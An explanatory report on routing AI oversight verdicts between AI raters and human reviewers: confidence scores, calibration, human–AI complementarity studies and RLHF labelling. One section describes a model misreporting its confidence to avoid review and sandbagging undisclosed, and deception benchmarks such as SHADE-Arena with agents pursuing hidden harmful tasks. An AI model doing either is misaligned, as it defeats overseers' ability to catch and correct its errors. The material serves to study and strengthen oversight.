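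*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that isotonic regression cut the calibration error of four models' stated confidence from between 0.16 and 0.27 to between 0.005 and 0.032. But the AUROC of that confidence was only 0.53 to 0.60, and rescaling did not improve it, so the calibrated scores were still of little use for identifying wrong answers.

Rescaling can improve discrimination if the company fits a separate curve to each kind of question, because this corrects a score that is, say, too high on legal questions and too low on medical ones. Fitting a single curve to all questions can make calibration look better than it is. After Shi and colleagues rescaled their scores, calibration error was 0.04 to 0.09 across all their datasets combined but 0.14 to 0.18 within individual datasets. A company that checks only medical answers, for example,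 would see something like the larger error.

### How well the scores separate right from wrong

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that most published AUROC values on realistic factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, the same AUROC as the two better raters in the table. With either of those raters, people would review 400 verdicts and find 240 mistakes. The other 160 verdicts would already be right, and 60 mistakes would go unreviewed. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* estimates that filtering out errors loses a negligible share of useful answers, below 5%, only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. It finds no method close to that on tasks that depend on knowledge.

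Shi and colleagues tested how well models' stated confidence predicted their mistakes on tasks closer to oversight, such as judging whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a message deceptive. AUROC was 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash, neither of which is a current model. For people, they used agreement within a committee of three as the score, which had an AUROC of 0.64. The routing rule requires an estimate of the person's accuracy as well as the model's, and the person's mistakes seem harder to predict. An estimator trained to predict whether people would answer a question correctly had an AUROC of only 0.61.

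Even these modest figures can overstate how well a score predicts mistakes. If a test mixes easy and hard datasets, a score can appear predictive because it is higher on the easy ones, even if it can't distinguish mistakes from correct answers within either. For Qwen, Shi and colleagues therefore computed AUROC within each dataset and averaged the results.

| Score for Qwen3.5-9B | Knowledge tasks | Safety tasks | Overall |
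|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five samples | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Trained estimator | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Ceiling | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Overall, the difference between agreement and the estimator is small enough to be chance. On safety tasks the estimator was clearly better, and it needed a fifth of the computation. The ceiling comes from a hypothetical predictor that is given the results of the model's other four attempts at the same question. Those results predict whether the fifth answer is right so well that most of Qwen's mistakes must come from the question rather than from bad luck in a particular attempt. In principle a better score could find more of these mistakes, since the existing scores achieve only a little over half of the possible improvement over random guessing.

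The timing of a model's confidence estimate also matters. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for an estimate before and after they answered. On mathematics, the AUROC for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.50 before answering to 0.79 after. The improvement was modest for factual recall, perhaps because writing out a fact reveals less than working through a problem. A router that reads only the question takes little compute to run, but it may lack the most useful evidence.

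The weakest results come from a task central to oversight. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in 306 transcripts from three deception tests, and it was right on 76.8%. They then tried 19 ways of scoring its confidence and 20 rescaled versions, and the best had an AUROC of 0.523. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents do an ordinary job and may also pursue a hidden harmful one, the model was right on only 59.4% of transcripts while its confidence stayed high. Rescaling can't fix a score that contains almost no information about which verdicts are wrong.

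The 0.50 may not hold in general. Xu and colleagues labelled a SHADE-Arena transcript deceptive only if the agent succeeded at its hidden task, so a model that confidently spots a failed attempt is marked wrong. Shi and colleagues found a SHADE-Arena transcript where this may have happened. It contained the data theft that the model had described but was not labelled deceptive. GPT-5-mini is also small and old. The trained estimator's 0.73 on safety tasks comes from two of the same three tests, with a different model answering, so at least some of the mistakes on those tests are predictable.

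### Mistakes made with high confidence

A cut-off sends only low-scoring cases to people, so they never see mistakes that have high scores. Even a score that predicts mistakes well will miss some. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested systems that classify requests, and their AUROC values were high, between 0.80 and 0.96. Yet one system was wrong on 6 of the 819 Portuguese requests for which its confidence was 0.97 or more, an error rate of 0.7%, which is compatible with good calibration. If the company's AI rater had the same error rate on 80,000 confident verdicts, it would make nearly 600 mistakes that no reviewer would see. These mistakes wouldn't show up in the company's records either, because the records would contain human judgements only on low-confidence cases. To find them, the company would have to check some confident verdicts too, for instance through random audits.

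Agreement among a model's samples cannot separate right verdicts from wrong ones when the samples are unanimous. Qwen gave the same verdict all five times on 62% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts, and agreement had an AUROC of 0.56 on this test, compared with 0.67 for the trained estimator. Another test used by Shi and colleagues concerns whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. On 39 unsafe tasks, all five of Sonnet's samples gave the wrong answer while the human committee was right. The router kept the model's answer on these tasks because even a unanimous committee could only tie with the model's score, and ties were settled in the model's favour.

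These misses were concentrated in safety and deception tasks. On the three datasets of that kind, the agreement router and both versions of the prompted question-only router all missed the same human corrections, about 59% of those available. On the other five, the share that all three missed was 3% or 4%. Switching between these routers would therefore help least on the tasks where a missed mistake may do the most harm.

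A stricter cut-off can even make the remaining verdicts less accurate. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that this can happen if and only if some band of confidence is more accurate than everything above it. Suppose an AI rater is right 90% of the time when its confidence is between 0.8 and 0.9, but only 80% of the time above 0.9, because fluent answers with invented references make it very confident. Raising the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9 would remove the more accurate group and leave verdicts that are right only 80% of the time. The company can look for such bands in a sample with known answers before it starts routing.

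A sample from last year may not be enough, though. Doku distinguishes uncertainty caused by too little data from uncertainty caused by changed circumstances. In an experiment with film ratings, a confidence score based on the number of past ratings worked well when the problem was missing data. But when Doku trained the system on earlier ratings and tested it on later ones, raising the cut-off on that score lowered accuracy as often as discarding predictions at random did. Disagreement among several models worked better, but not perfectly. The AUROC of a classifier trained to spot exceptional cases also fell under such shifts, from 0.71 to about 0.62. Film ratings are very different from AI oversight, but an AI rater faces a similar change whenever a developer replaces the chatbot it grades.

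Some confident-looking mistakes are guesses. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lets models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. In fall 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% in September, down from 92% for its predecessor. The firm revised the test shortly afterward, so the comparison with the Gemini models is only approximate.

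If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 51% means it gives wrong answers to about 20 of the other 40 and declines the rest, while a rate of 4% means it gives fewer than two wrong answers. Refusals are easy to route because the model has already marked those cases as too hard. Wrong answers look like any others, so the higher the rate, the more a company depends on a confidence score to pick them out. The rate doesn't measure how well such a score would work, since a model might guess often and still give its guesses low confidence. It also includes errors that weren't guesses.

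### When a model has a reason to avoid review

The experiments above measured models that had no obvious reason to hide their mistakes, but training can create one by accident. If a company rewards its AI rater for sending fewer cases to people, because each review costs $3, the rater earns more reward by stating high confidence, whether or not its verdict is right. Its stated confidence can then rise without any intention to deceive. The company can penalise confident mistakes, but only the ones that somebody finds.

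An agent could also misreport its confidence deliberately. If low confidence triggers a review, an agent pursuing something its developers would stop has an incentive to report high confidence. Asking it several times gives little protection, because it can repeat the same misleading answer. A model might also do worse work on some kinds of task without disclosing it. If its effort depended on what it believed a task was for, its past accuracy could be a poor guide to its accuracy on the next case, even if the routing didn't use confidence scores.

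The score could instead come from something other than the model being overseen. The company partly does this already, because an AI rater judges the chatbot's answers without using the chatbot's own confidence. The rater's confidence in its verdicts is still self-reported, so a second model could score those verdicts too. That helps only when the second model doesn't make the same mistakes, and in Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of Sonnet and Gemini were more closely related to each other than to people's. If both models misjudge the same misleading answer, the second model's agreement makes the wrong verdict look more reliable.

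The trained estimator is not fully independent of Qwen, because it is built from Qwen and relies on the reasoning that Qwen writes. Without that reasoning, its average AUROC falls by 0.14, to 0.59. A model with a reason to avoid review would therefore be writing much of the evidence that the estimator uses.

A probe doesn't rely on what the model says, and in the small vision model, internal signals contained much more information than stated confidence did. But Shi and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary mistakes with known answers. A deliberate misstatement may look different internally, and labelled examples are hard to collect because successful misstatements go unnoticed. The company could use several scores and call in a person whenever any of them is low. That would make review harder to avoid, but it would use more of the 5,000 slots on false alarms, and the company would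 still accept every wrong verdict on which all the scores were high.

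## Do people improve the result on cases where the model is unsure?

Finding the AI rater's likely mistakes only helps if people then do better on those cases. Earlier research gave little reason to assume they would. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 studies. Jain and colleagues summarise it as finding that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two alone, and that people find it hardest to add anything when the AI is the better judge. Working together is more likely to help when people are more accurate than the AI, or when the AI does only part of the task.

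Routing can avoid this problem by sending people only the cases they handle better than the AI does. Researchers call it complementarity when people and AI together do better than either alone. Three studies have looked for it in work that resembles AI oversight. Rishub Jain, a lead author of Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, later directed the other two, so the three share many methods and aren't fully independent tests.

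### Routing to people who work alone

The 1,918 sentences in the Google DeepMind study came from real conversations with Gemini in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels, with three votes per sentence. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times on every sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict. Jain and colleagues recruited 475 people to do the same job from Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants, and did not select them for skill at checking facts.

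The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, a single person on 75.1%, and a majority vote of people on 80.6%. When people took over the 280 sentences on which the AI rater's confidence was 0.62 or lower, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. This agrees with the gain identity. Those sentences make up 14.6% of the set, and people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI rater on them, so the gain should be 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points.

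The gain is probably a little too high because Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off on these same sentences, but it doesn't depend on that exact cut-off. A range of cut-offs below 0.74 beat the AI rater, and when hundreds of people rated the sentences again later, the same cut-off gave 90.3%. This only partly confirms the gain, because the sentences and the AI verdicts hadn't changed and the people had more practice.

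Xu and colleagues tried routing on a much wider mixture of tasks. Their 1,586 items came from eight sources and included graduate-level science questions, long reading passages, questions that require a web search, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and at least three of 420 people recruited through Prolific also answered each one. Xu and colleagues used 40% of the items to calibrate confidence and set cut-offs, then measured accuracy on the other 952.

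GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of those items and the human majority on 49.9%. The best routers reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or four items. People could have corrected 85 of GPT-5-mini's mistakes (an opportunity of 8.9%), but the router sent them only 9 of these. On the other 76, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 0.70, well above the cut-off. Even a cut-off chosen using the test items themselves would have gained only 0.6 points.

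A difference of four items could easily be due to chance. Before the study, Xu and colleagues calculated that they would need about 1,500 items to detect an effect as large as the one in the fact-checking study. They collected enough, but used 634 of them to set the router. They estimate that a study of this size would have a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.4 points, barely more than the 5% chance that a standard significance test detects an effect when there is none. The result is therefore compatible with a small benefit, no benefit or slight harm.

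Shi and colleagues tested routing under conditions that should have suited it better. They chose 3,957 items that resemble oversight work, such as deciding whether a chatbot's last message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. They left out tasks on which a screening model scored 70% or more, so that there would be plenty of mistakes to correct. This also makes the items harder than a company's ordinary traffic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3% of the items and committees of three people on 62.5%. The committees were right and Claude was wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), so an oracle router, which always picks the right answer if either has it, would reach 78.0%.

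Real routers achieved almost none of this gain. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, rescaling method and human–model pairing. Even the best routing policy for each combination was, on average, 0.3 points less accurate than the human or the model alone, whichever was better. They picked each best policy after seeing the test results, so a company that had to choose in advance should expect slightly lower accuracy.

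Routing did improve accuracy for some pairings. On the 3,163 held-out test items, a router that compared Sonnet's confidence with people's reached 67.9%, while Sonnet alone scored 67.0% and people alone 64.6%. The average over the 260 combinations is lower partly because it compares each router with whichever was better on that dataset, people or the model. On CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, routing raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash from 67.0% to 70.0%, but people alone scored 71.0%. Giving people every question would therefore have been best, but a company that didn't know this in advance would still do better with the router than with Gemini alone.

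Several routers gave nearly all the work to either people or the model. The cut-off fitted to Gemini's confidence sent people only 54 of the 3,163 items. A logistic regression that used both people's and Gemini's confidence always chose Gemini, so it missed all 418 items on which people could have corrected the model. The question-only probe that Shi and colleagues trained on Qwen3.5-9B sent people 95.8% of the questions and got only 13 more right than people did alone.

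In all three studies, routing did best on questions of fact that a person can look up. The Google DeepMind study consisted entirely of such questions. Three of the four items that Xu and colleagues gained came from a set of questions that call for a web search. On a similar set, Shi and colleagues raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2% by routing between Sonnet and people, but Gemini, which scored 89.2% alone, gained at most 0.4 points from routing. A person who looks up the answer again may find evidence that the model missed, but this explanation is a guess because Shi and colleagues did not record whether their participants searched the web.

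### Which mistakes people can correct

The opportunity depends on how accurate each side is and on how far their mistakes overlap. If people and the model made mistakes independently, the opportunity would be the share of cases people get right multiplied by the share the model gets wrong. For Sonnet that would be 0.625 × 0.347, or 21.7%. The measured figure was 12.7%, because items that are hard for Sonnet tend to be hard for people too. Shi and colleagues express this as

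opportunity = P(person right) × P(model wrong) − excess joint error,

where P means the share of cases and excess joint error is how much more often both sides are wrong than they would be if their mistakes were independent. Here it is 9.0 points.

The same calculation for Xu and colleagues gives 15.5% under independence, compared with the 8.9% they measured. In both studies, overlap removed about two-fifths of the opportunity. The smaller opportunity in the earlier study therefore seems to come mostly from how well people and the model each performed separately, especially from people being right only half the time.

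Two models' mistakes overlap even more than a model's and people's do. On a scale where 0 means that two judges' successes and failures are unrelated and 1 means that they coincide, Shi and colleagues measured 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 between a model and people. An oracle router choosing between the two models would reach 74.9%, while one choosing between people and either model would reach at least 78.1%. People were less accurate overall than Gemini but corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, so a company choosing a second judge by accuracy alone could easily pick the less useful one.

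People and models sometimes make different mistakes. In one test used by Xu and colleagues, an AI tutor secretly tries to get the user to do something unsafe. People caught the tutor steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini caught suspicious links. In a test about insider trading, Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that people cleared, and people wrongly called two deceptive that Sonnet cleared. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that people missed. On one group of household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet would have carried out, and Sonnet refused two that people would have allowed.

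A router could try to use patterns like these. Shi and colleagues wrote the patterns from the earlier study into the instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, their prompted router. Without worked examples, it scored on average 1.1 points below the AI alone, and with them it scored 1.2 points below. Neither difference is statistically significant, but there is no sign that the patterns carried over to the new tasks.

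People aren't reliably better than a model on the cases where it is unsure. Shi and colleagues looked at items on which no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. When people and Sonnet disagreed on such items in CulturalBench, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times. When they disagreed on such items in a set of reasoning puzzles, people were right 11 times and Sonnet 17 times.

For CulturalBench, the number of statements Sonnet marked true was more informative. Each question offers several statements to mark true or false, and usually exactly one is true. When Sonnet marked more than one as true, people were right in 96 disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 and people in 20. A router could count the statements marked true without needing a confidence score. However, Shi and colleagues found the pattern by looking through results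 they already had, so it is a hypothesis to test on new questions.

### Showing people the model's work

A company that sends a case to a person could also show them what the AI rater found. This takes little extra work because the AI rater has already searched for evidence and written out its reasoning. Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, with a separate group of about 72 people in each. One group worked alone. The others saw search results only, search results with selected quotations, various combinations of the AI rater's reasoning, verdict and confidence, or a short "debate" in which two AI outputs argued for opposite verdicts.

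In this round, unassisted individuals were right 67.3% of the time on the 280 low-confidence sentences. Search results with quotations raised accuracy to 73.3%, and no other form of assistance produced a statistically significant improvement.

| What people saw | AI rater right | AI rater wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
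| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI rater's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences.)

When people saw the AI rater's reasoning and verdicts, they became much more accurate where it was right and much less accurate where it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy changed little even though people relied on the AI rater far too much. Jain and colleagues also found significant over-reliance when people saw a verdict with a confidence score. They didn't find significant over-reliance when people saw only the verdict, although people were still somewhat less accurate on the AI rater's mistakes.

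Quotations seem to work better because people can use them without accepting the AI rater's conclusion. The AI rater may reach a wrong verdict by misreading a good source, and a person who sees only the source can still read it correctly.

People over-relied on the AI's output even though the interface warned them in several places that it could mislead. Jain and colleagues also offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. The bonus helped unassisted people on the sentences that the AI rater got wrong, but people who saw the rater's reasoning and verdicts did as badly on those sentences with the bonus as without it.

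The debate group scored 64.9%, which is not significantly different from working alone. Its members showed no over-reliance on the AI rater, but they got no benefit when it was right, so they may have ignored the material. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides. This result is weak evidence against debate as an oversight method.

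Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the 122 test items where the model's confidence was lowest. People's individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above GPT-5-mini's 37.7%. Their majority-vote accuracy rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

Most of the improvement came from cases that GPT-5-mini would have got right on its own. On those 46 items, individual accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 items it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. People still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time on these 76 items, and when they did, they were right only 22% of the time. Suggestions helped with long passages because readers then knew what to look for. They did harm on tedious work, such as evaluating a deeply nested logical expression, where a careful person could get the answer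 alone but could also accept a wrong suggestion to avoid the effort.

A person can raise the system's accuracy above the AI's only by correcting the AI's mistakes, because copying a correct verdict adds nothing to a system that already has it. Assistance that makes people agree with the AI more often can therefore raise their average accuracy while reducing the potential gain from routing cases to them.

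The results from Shi and colleagues fit this worry. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons. The interface showed the candidates in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence, to discourage raters from simply taking its top answer. Committee accuracy barely changed overall, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong. Since Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of all items, the opportunity for people to improve the result, measured as the share of all items that Sonnet got wrong and the committee got right, shrank from 12.7% to about 7.1%.

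The right answer was often among the candidates shown to people. In a test of lie detection, when Sonnet's favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Showing people the model's candidates can remove the benefit of sending them a case the model is unsure about. In one transcript from this test, Sonnet wrongly called a trading agent's report to its manager deceptive, with confidence low enough for a router to send the case to a person. The agent had bought shares after repeated insider tips, but its report mentioned the tips, so the correct label is "not deceptive". All three people who worked without assistance got this right. All three who saw Sonnet's candidates made the same mistake as Sonnet, although they were less confident than the people working alone.

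Routing can also remove the benefits of assisting people while keeping the harm. In a comparison on 1,936 test items, the router kept the model's answer on 60% to 70% of them, so most of the help people had received on cases the model got right was redundant. But on cases that Sonnet got wrong, the combined system was 7.2 points less accurate with assisted people than with unassisted ones.

These comparisons don't prove that assistance caused the change. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate Prolific study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The assistants also couldn't search the web, although the standalone models could on the factual tasks. This may explain why showing Sonnet's candidates cut human accuracy by 26.3 points on questions that call for a search. Jain and colleagues compared separate groups within a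 single round and also found that showing verdicts with reasoning made people do worse on cases the AI got wrong, which makes a causal effect more likely.

Small errors in data handling can also look like effects of assistance. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues initially kept about seven unassisted answers per question but only about three assisted ones. Larger committees vote more accurately, so this imbalance made the unassisted group look better than it was. On CulturalBench, a program that read the answers discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ratings because of their format, but almost none from one assisted group. They corrected both problems before reporting their results.

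### Giving people only part of a case

A model can also divide a single case into smaller questions and ask people about only some of them, which Xu and colleagues call subtask delegation. In their study, GPT-5-mini broke each item into nearly nine subtasks on average and gave each an answer and a confidence score. People had to answer the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, which were about one in five, and could change its answers to the others. GPT-5-mini then combined all the subtask answers into a final answer.

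Splitting the 122 low-confidence items into subtasks gave 29.5% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 35.2% for unassisted people. On 20 questions that chain several facts together, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, because a person can look up each fact separately. Accuracy on long reading passages also rose, from 37.5% to 62.5%, but GPT-5-mini did all but 0.5% of those subtasks and scored no higher than when it answered alone. On 12 graduate-level science questions, many of which require considering several expert-level constraints at once, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%.

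Delegation produced the wrong answer on all 17 deception items, which is far worse than guessing because the questions are yes-or-no. Unassisted people answered 9 of them correctly, and GPT-5-mini answered 14.

The problem was how GPT-5-mini divided the cases into subtasks. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks were about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks. GPT-5-mini was confident about all 14, so none went to people. Nobody was asked the only question that mattered, which was whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. This failure would be easy to miss in an oversight system because every subtask could still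 have a correct answer.

Shi and colleagues revised the method so that their assistant, Gemini, had to state the overall objective and explain how each subtask related to it, and could divide unresolved subtasks again. The collapse on deception didn't recur, and people using the revised method scored 48.0% on the lie-detection test, slightly above the 46.9% of unassisted people. Across all 3,957 items, committees reached 64.5%, compared with 62.5% without assistance.

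But the revised method had the same weakness as showing people complete answers. On items that Gemini got wrong, committee accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Gemini filled in answers wherever its confidence was high, which was 96% of the subtasks on CulturalBench. It left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions there, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of filling in missing ones.

Dividing a case into subtasks can even create mistakes that the model wouldn't make alone. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain singer-songwriter and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini's final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct, but the interface showed the three raters only the subtasks. Each rater started from a different name that Gemini had filled in and arrived at a different wrong director.

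### How practice changed the benefit

After finding that quotations helped, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with quotations to take majority votes. On the 280 routed sentences, the majority was right 84.5% of the time, and total accuracy reached 91.3%. The gain identity gives 0.146 × 24.0, or 3.5 points, which matches up to rounding. Routing to unassisted people had reached 89.3% total accuracy, so quotations appeared to add another two points.

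Some of the extra two points could come from practice, because the 89.3% came from the first round of ratings, while the round with quotations was open to everyone who had taken part before.

Results from a later round suggest that practice is a large part of the explanation. In that round, unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. (Their improvement by majority vote is unclear, because Jain and colleagues give the first-round figure as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another.) On the routed sentences, unassisted individuals improved from 67.3% to 74.1%, about the same as less practised people had scored with quotations.

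For these more experienced people, quotations no longer made a significant difference. Routing reached 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without. Showing everything, including the AI rater's verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the routed sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The later majority votes used fewer ratings per sentence, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier 91.3%. Even so, a company that tests assistance on new reviewers shouldn't assume that the result will hold a few months later. It would need to keep some reviewers unassisted to check.

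### Why the three results differ

The table compares the results of routing cases to unassisted people across the three studies. The fact-checks are from Jain and colleagues, the mixed tasks from Xu and colleagues, and the safety-related tasks from Shi and colleagues, whose results are for Sonnet on the held-out items.

| | Fact-checks | Mixed tasks | Safety-related tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items scored | 1,918 | 952 | 3,163 |
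| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.0% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 49.9% | 64.6% |
| Routing | 89.3% | 69.3% | 67.9% |
| Oracle router | not reported | 77.8% | 79.1% |

The quality of the confidence score explains much of the difference. In the fact-checking study, the score divided the sentences into a group where people were more accurate and a group where the AI rater was, which most routers don't do as cleanly. People were about 11 percentage points more accurate on the 280 sentences with low confidence. On the other 1,638, the figures imply that the AI rater was right about 92% of the time and people about 82%.

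For the mixed tasks, the model's confidence was least useful on the deception transcripts, where people could have helped most. These transcripts made up 19% of the test items but contained 33% of the mistakes that people could have corrected. An oracle router would have gained 21.9 points on SHADE-Arena alone. The actual router gained nothing there because GPT-5-mini's confidence on deception tasks barely predicted whether it was right.

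A low confidence score can also mean that a case is hard for people as well as the model. GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 0.52 on items that both got wrong, 0.65 on items that only people got right, and between 0.77 and 0.81 on items that the model got right. When a router lowers its cut-off to save human time, it therefore tends to keep sending people cases that they will also get wrong, and to leave the model with cases that people could have corrected. A better estimate of *m*(*x*) wouldn't fix this without an estimate of *h*(*x*).

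The accuracy gap between people and the AI also matters, because it affects how much harm a badly chosen case does. GPT-5-mini led people by 19 points. People were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on 8.9% of the items, while the reverse was true on 27.9%, so a router that sent cases to people at random would have introduced about three times as many errors as it fixed. In the fact-checking study, the AI rater led by 7 points. But a small gap isn't enough to make routing useful, since Sonnet led people by less than 3 points on the safety-related tasks and routing still gained little.

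Those tasks were probably harder to route because they were varied. A cut-off for fact-checking has to suit only one kind of question, whereas Shi and colleagues fitted each cut-off to a mixture of tasks and then applied it to all eight datasets, including two not used in the fitting. Fitting a separate cut-off for each task requires more labelled cases. Xu and colleagues set cut-offs for separate groups of tasks, and some groups had few items.

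All three studies used people from Prolific rather than subject specialists. That may be reasonable for everyday facts, but the human majority answer was right on only 44.3% of the graduate-level science questions and 12.5% of an even harder set of academic questions. Experts would presumably correct more of the model's mistakes on such questions. The fact-checkers also improved, which suggests that similar workers can do better with experience than they do in a first session. A company with trained reviewers could therefore see a larger improvement than in these studies, if its router can find the cases where their training helps.

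## Can training labels be divided between people and models?

The experiments on fact-checks and safety-related tasks measured how many verdicts were right. A company that trains a model on verdicts cares about how the trained model behaves. More accurate labels don't always improve that behavior, because some wrong labels do little harm and some correct ones have little effect on the model.

### From preference labels to a trained model

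Suppose the company has 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt. A reward model trained on raters' choices gives any answer A a score *r*(A). Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being chosen, and if A's score is 2 higher, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labelled pairs. The most common of these is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

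At one extreme, people label all 100,000 pairs. At the other, an AI model labels them all, sometimes following written principles. A formula from Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CoAct*, gives a reason to mix the two. Let *N*ₕ be the number of human labels, all correct, and *N*ₘ the number of AI labels, a share ε of which are wrong at random. Adding the AI labels to the human ones shrinks the trained model's shortfall from the best possible model by a factor of at least

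√(1 + *N*ₘ(1 − 2ε)² / *N*ₕ).

If the AI rater is wrong 20% of the time, each of its labels is worth 0.36 of a human one. Adding 95,000 AI labels to the company's 5,000 human labels would then divide the shortfall by 2.8. An AI rater that is wrong half the time adds nothing. The formula assumes that people never make mistakes and that the AI rater's mistakes have no pattern, and neither is true in practice.

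### Asking people where reward models disagree

Researchers chose which comparisons to give people before AI labels were good enough to use. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, covering less than 1% of what the agents did. The researchers trained several reward models on different samples of the labels, then asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this method a crude approximation and found that it made the results worse in some tasks.

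Choosing which pairs to label by the model's uncertainty didn't work well for language models either. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found no benefit over choosing pairs at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer method that picks the prompts a model is least sure how to answer, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in estimated reward. This method raised the trained models' win rates no more than random choice did, even with judges from the GPT-5 family, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some training runs of one small model, Gemma-2B, from collapsing. The trained models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

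Other ways of choosing pairs have done better. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat ordinary datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. Its methods favour pairs in which one answer is predicted to be much better than the other, and a person would probably find many of those pairs easy.

These methods leave the unchosen pairs unlabeled. In routing, the AI rater labels them, so a human label is valuable mainly where it replaces a wrong AI label.

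### RLTHF: looking for the AI's mistakes

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a system to find those wrong labels. First, a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o labels every pair of answers by choosing one and rejecting the other. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs. The system ranks the pairs by the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score.

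A reward model's scores can contradict its own training labels because the model mostly learns patterns that many labels share. If GPT-4o usually chooses polite answers but chose a rude one in a particular pair, that pair will be near the bottom of the ranking. The system automatically reverses the labels at the very bottom, and people start labelling just above them.

The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on AI labels from the upper part of the ranking. The system leaves out much of the doubtful middle at first and includes more of it as the labels improve. It then ranks the pairs again and repeats the cycle. To save work, the cycle uses only a random quarter of the dataset. People label 4% of that quarter in each round, and the last reward model labels the whole dataset.

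Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues tested RLTHF on two public datasets: HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 training pairs of chatbot answers, and TL;DR, which has 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF raised accuracy on held-out pairs from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, and human labels for 7% of TL;DR raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The team describes these results as matching full human labelling. Per human label, RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy as random selection on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR.

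Besides finding the right pairs, RLTHF had to repeat the process and filter out doubtful AI labels. In a test that started with labels from a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, five rounds of RLTHF raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without the repetition and filtering, accuracy reached only 75.8%. A few thousand corrections have little effect on a reward model that also learns from many more uncorrected mistakes.

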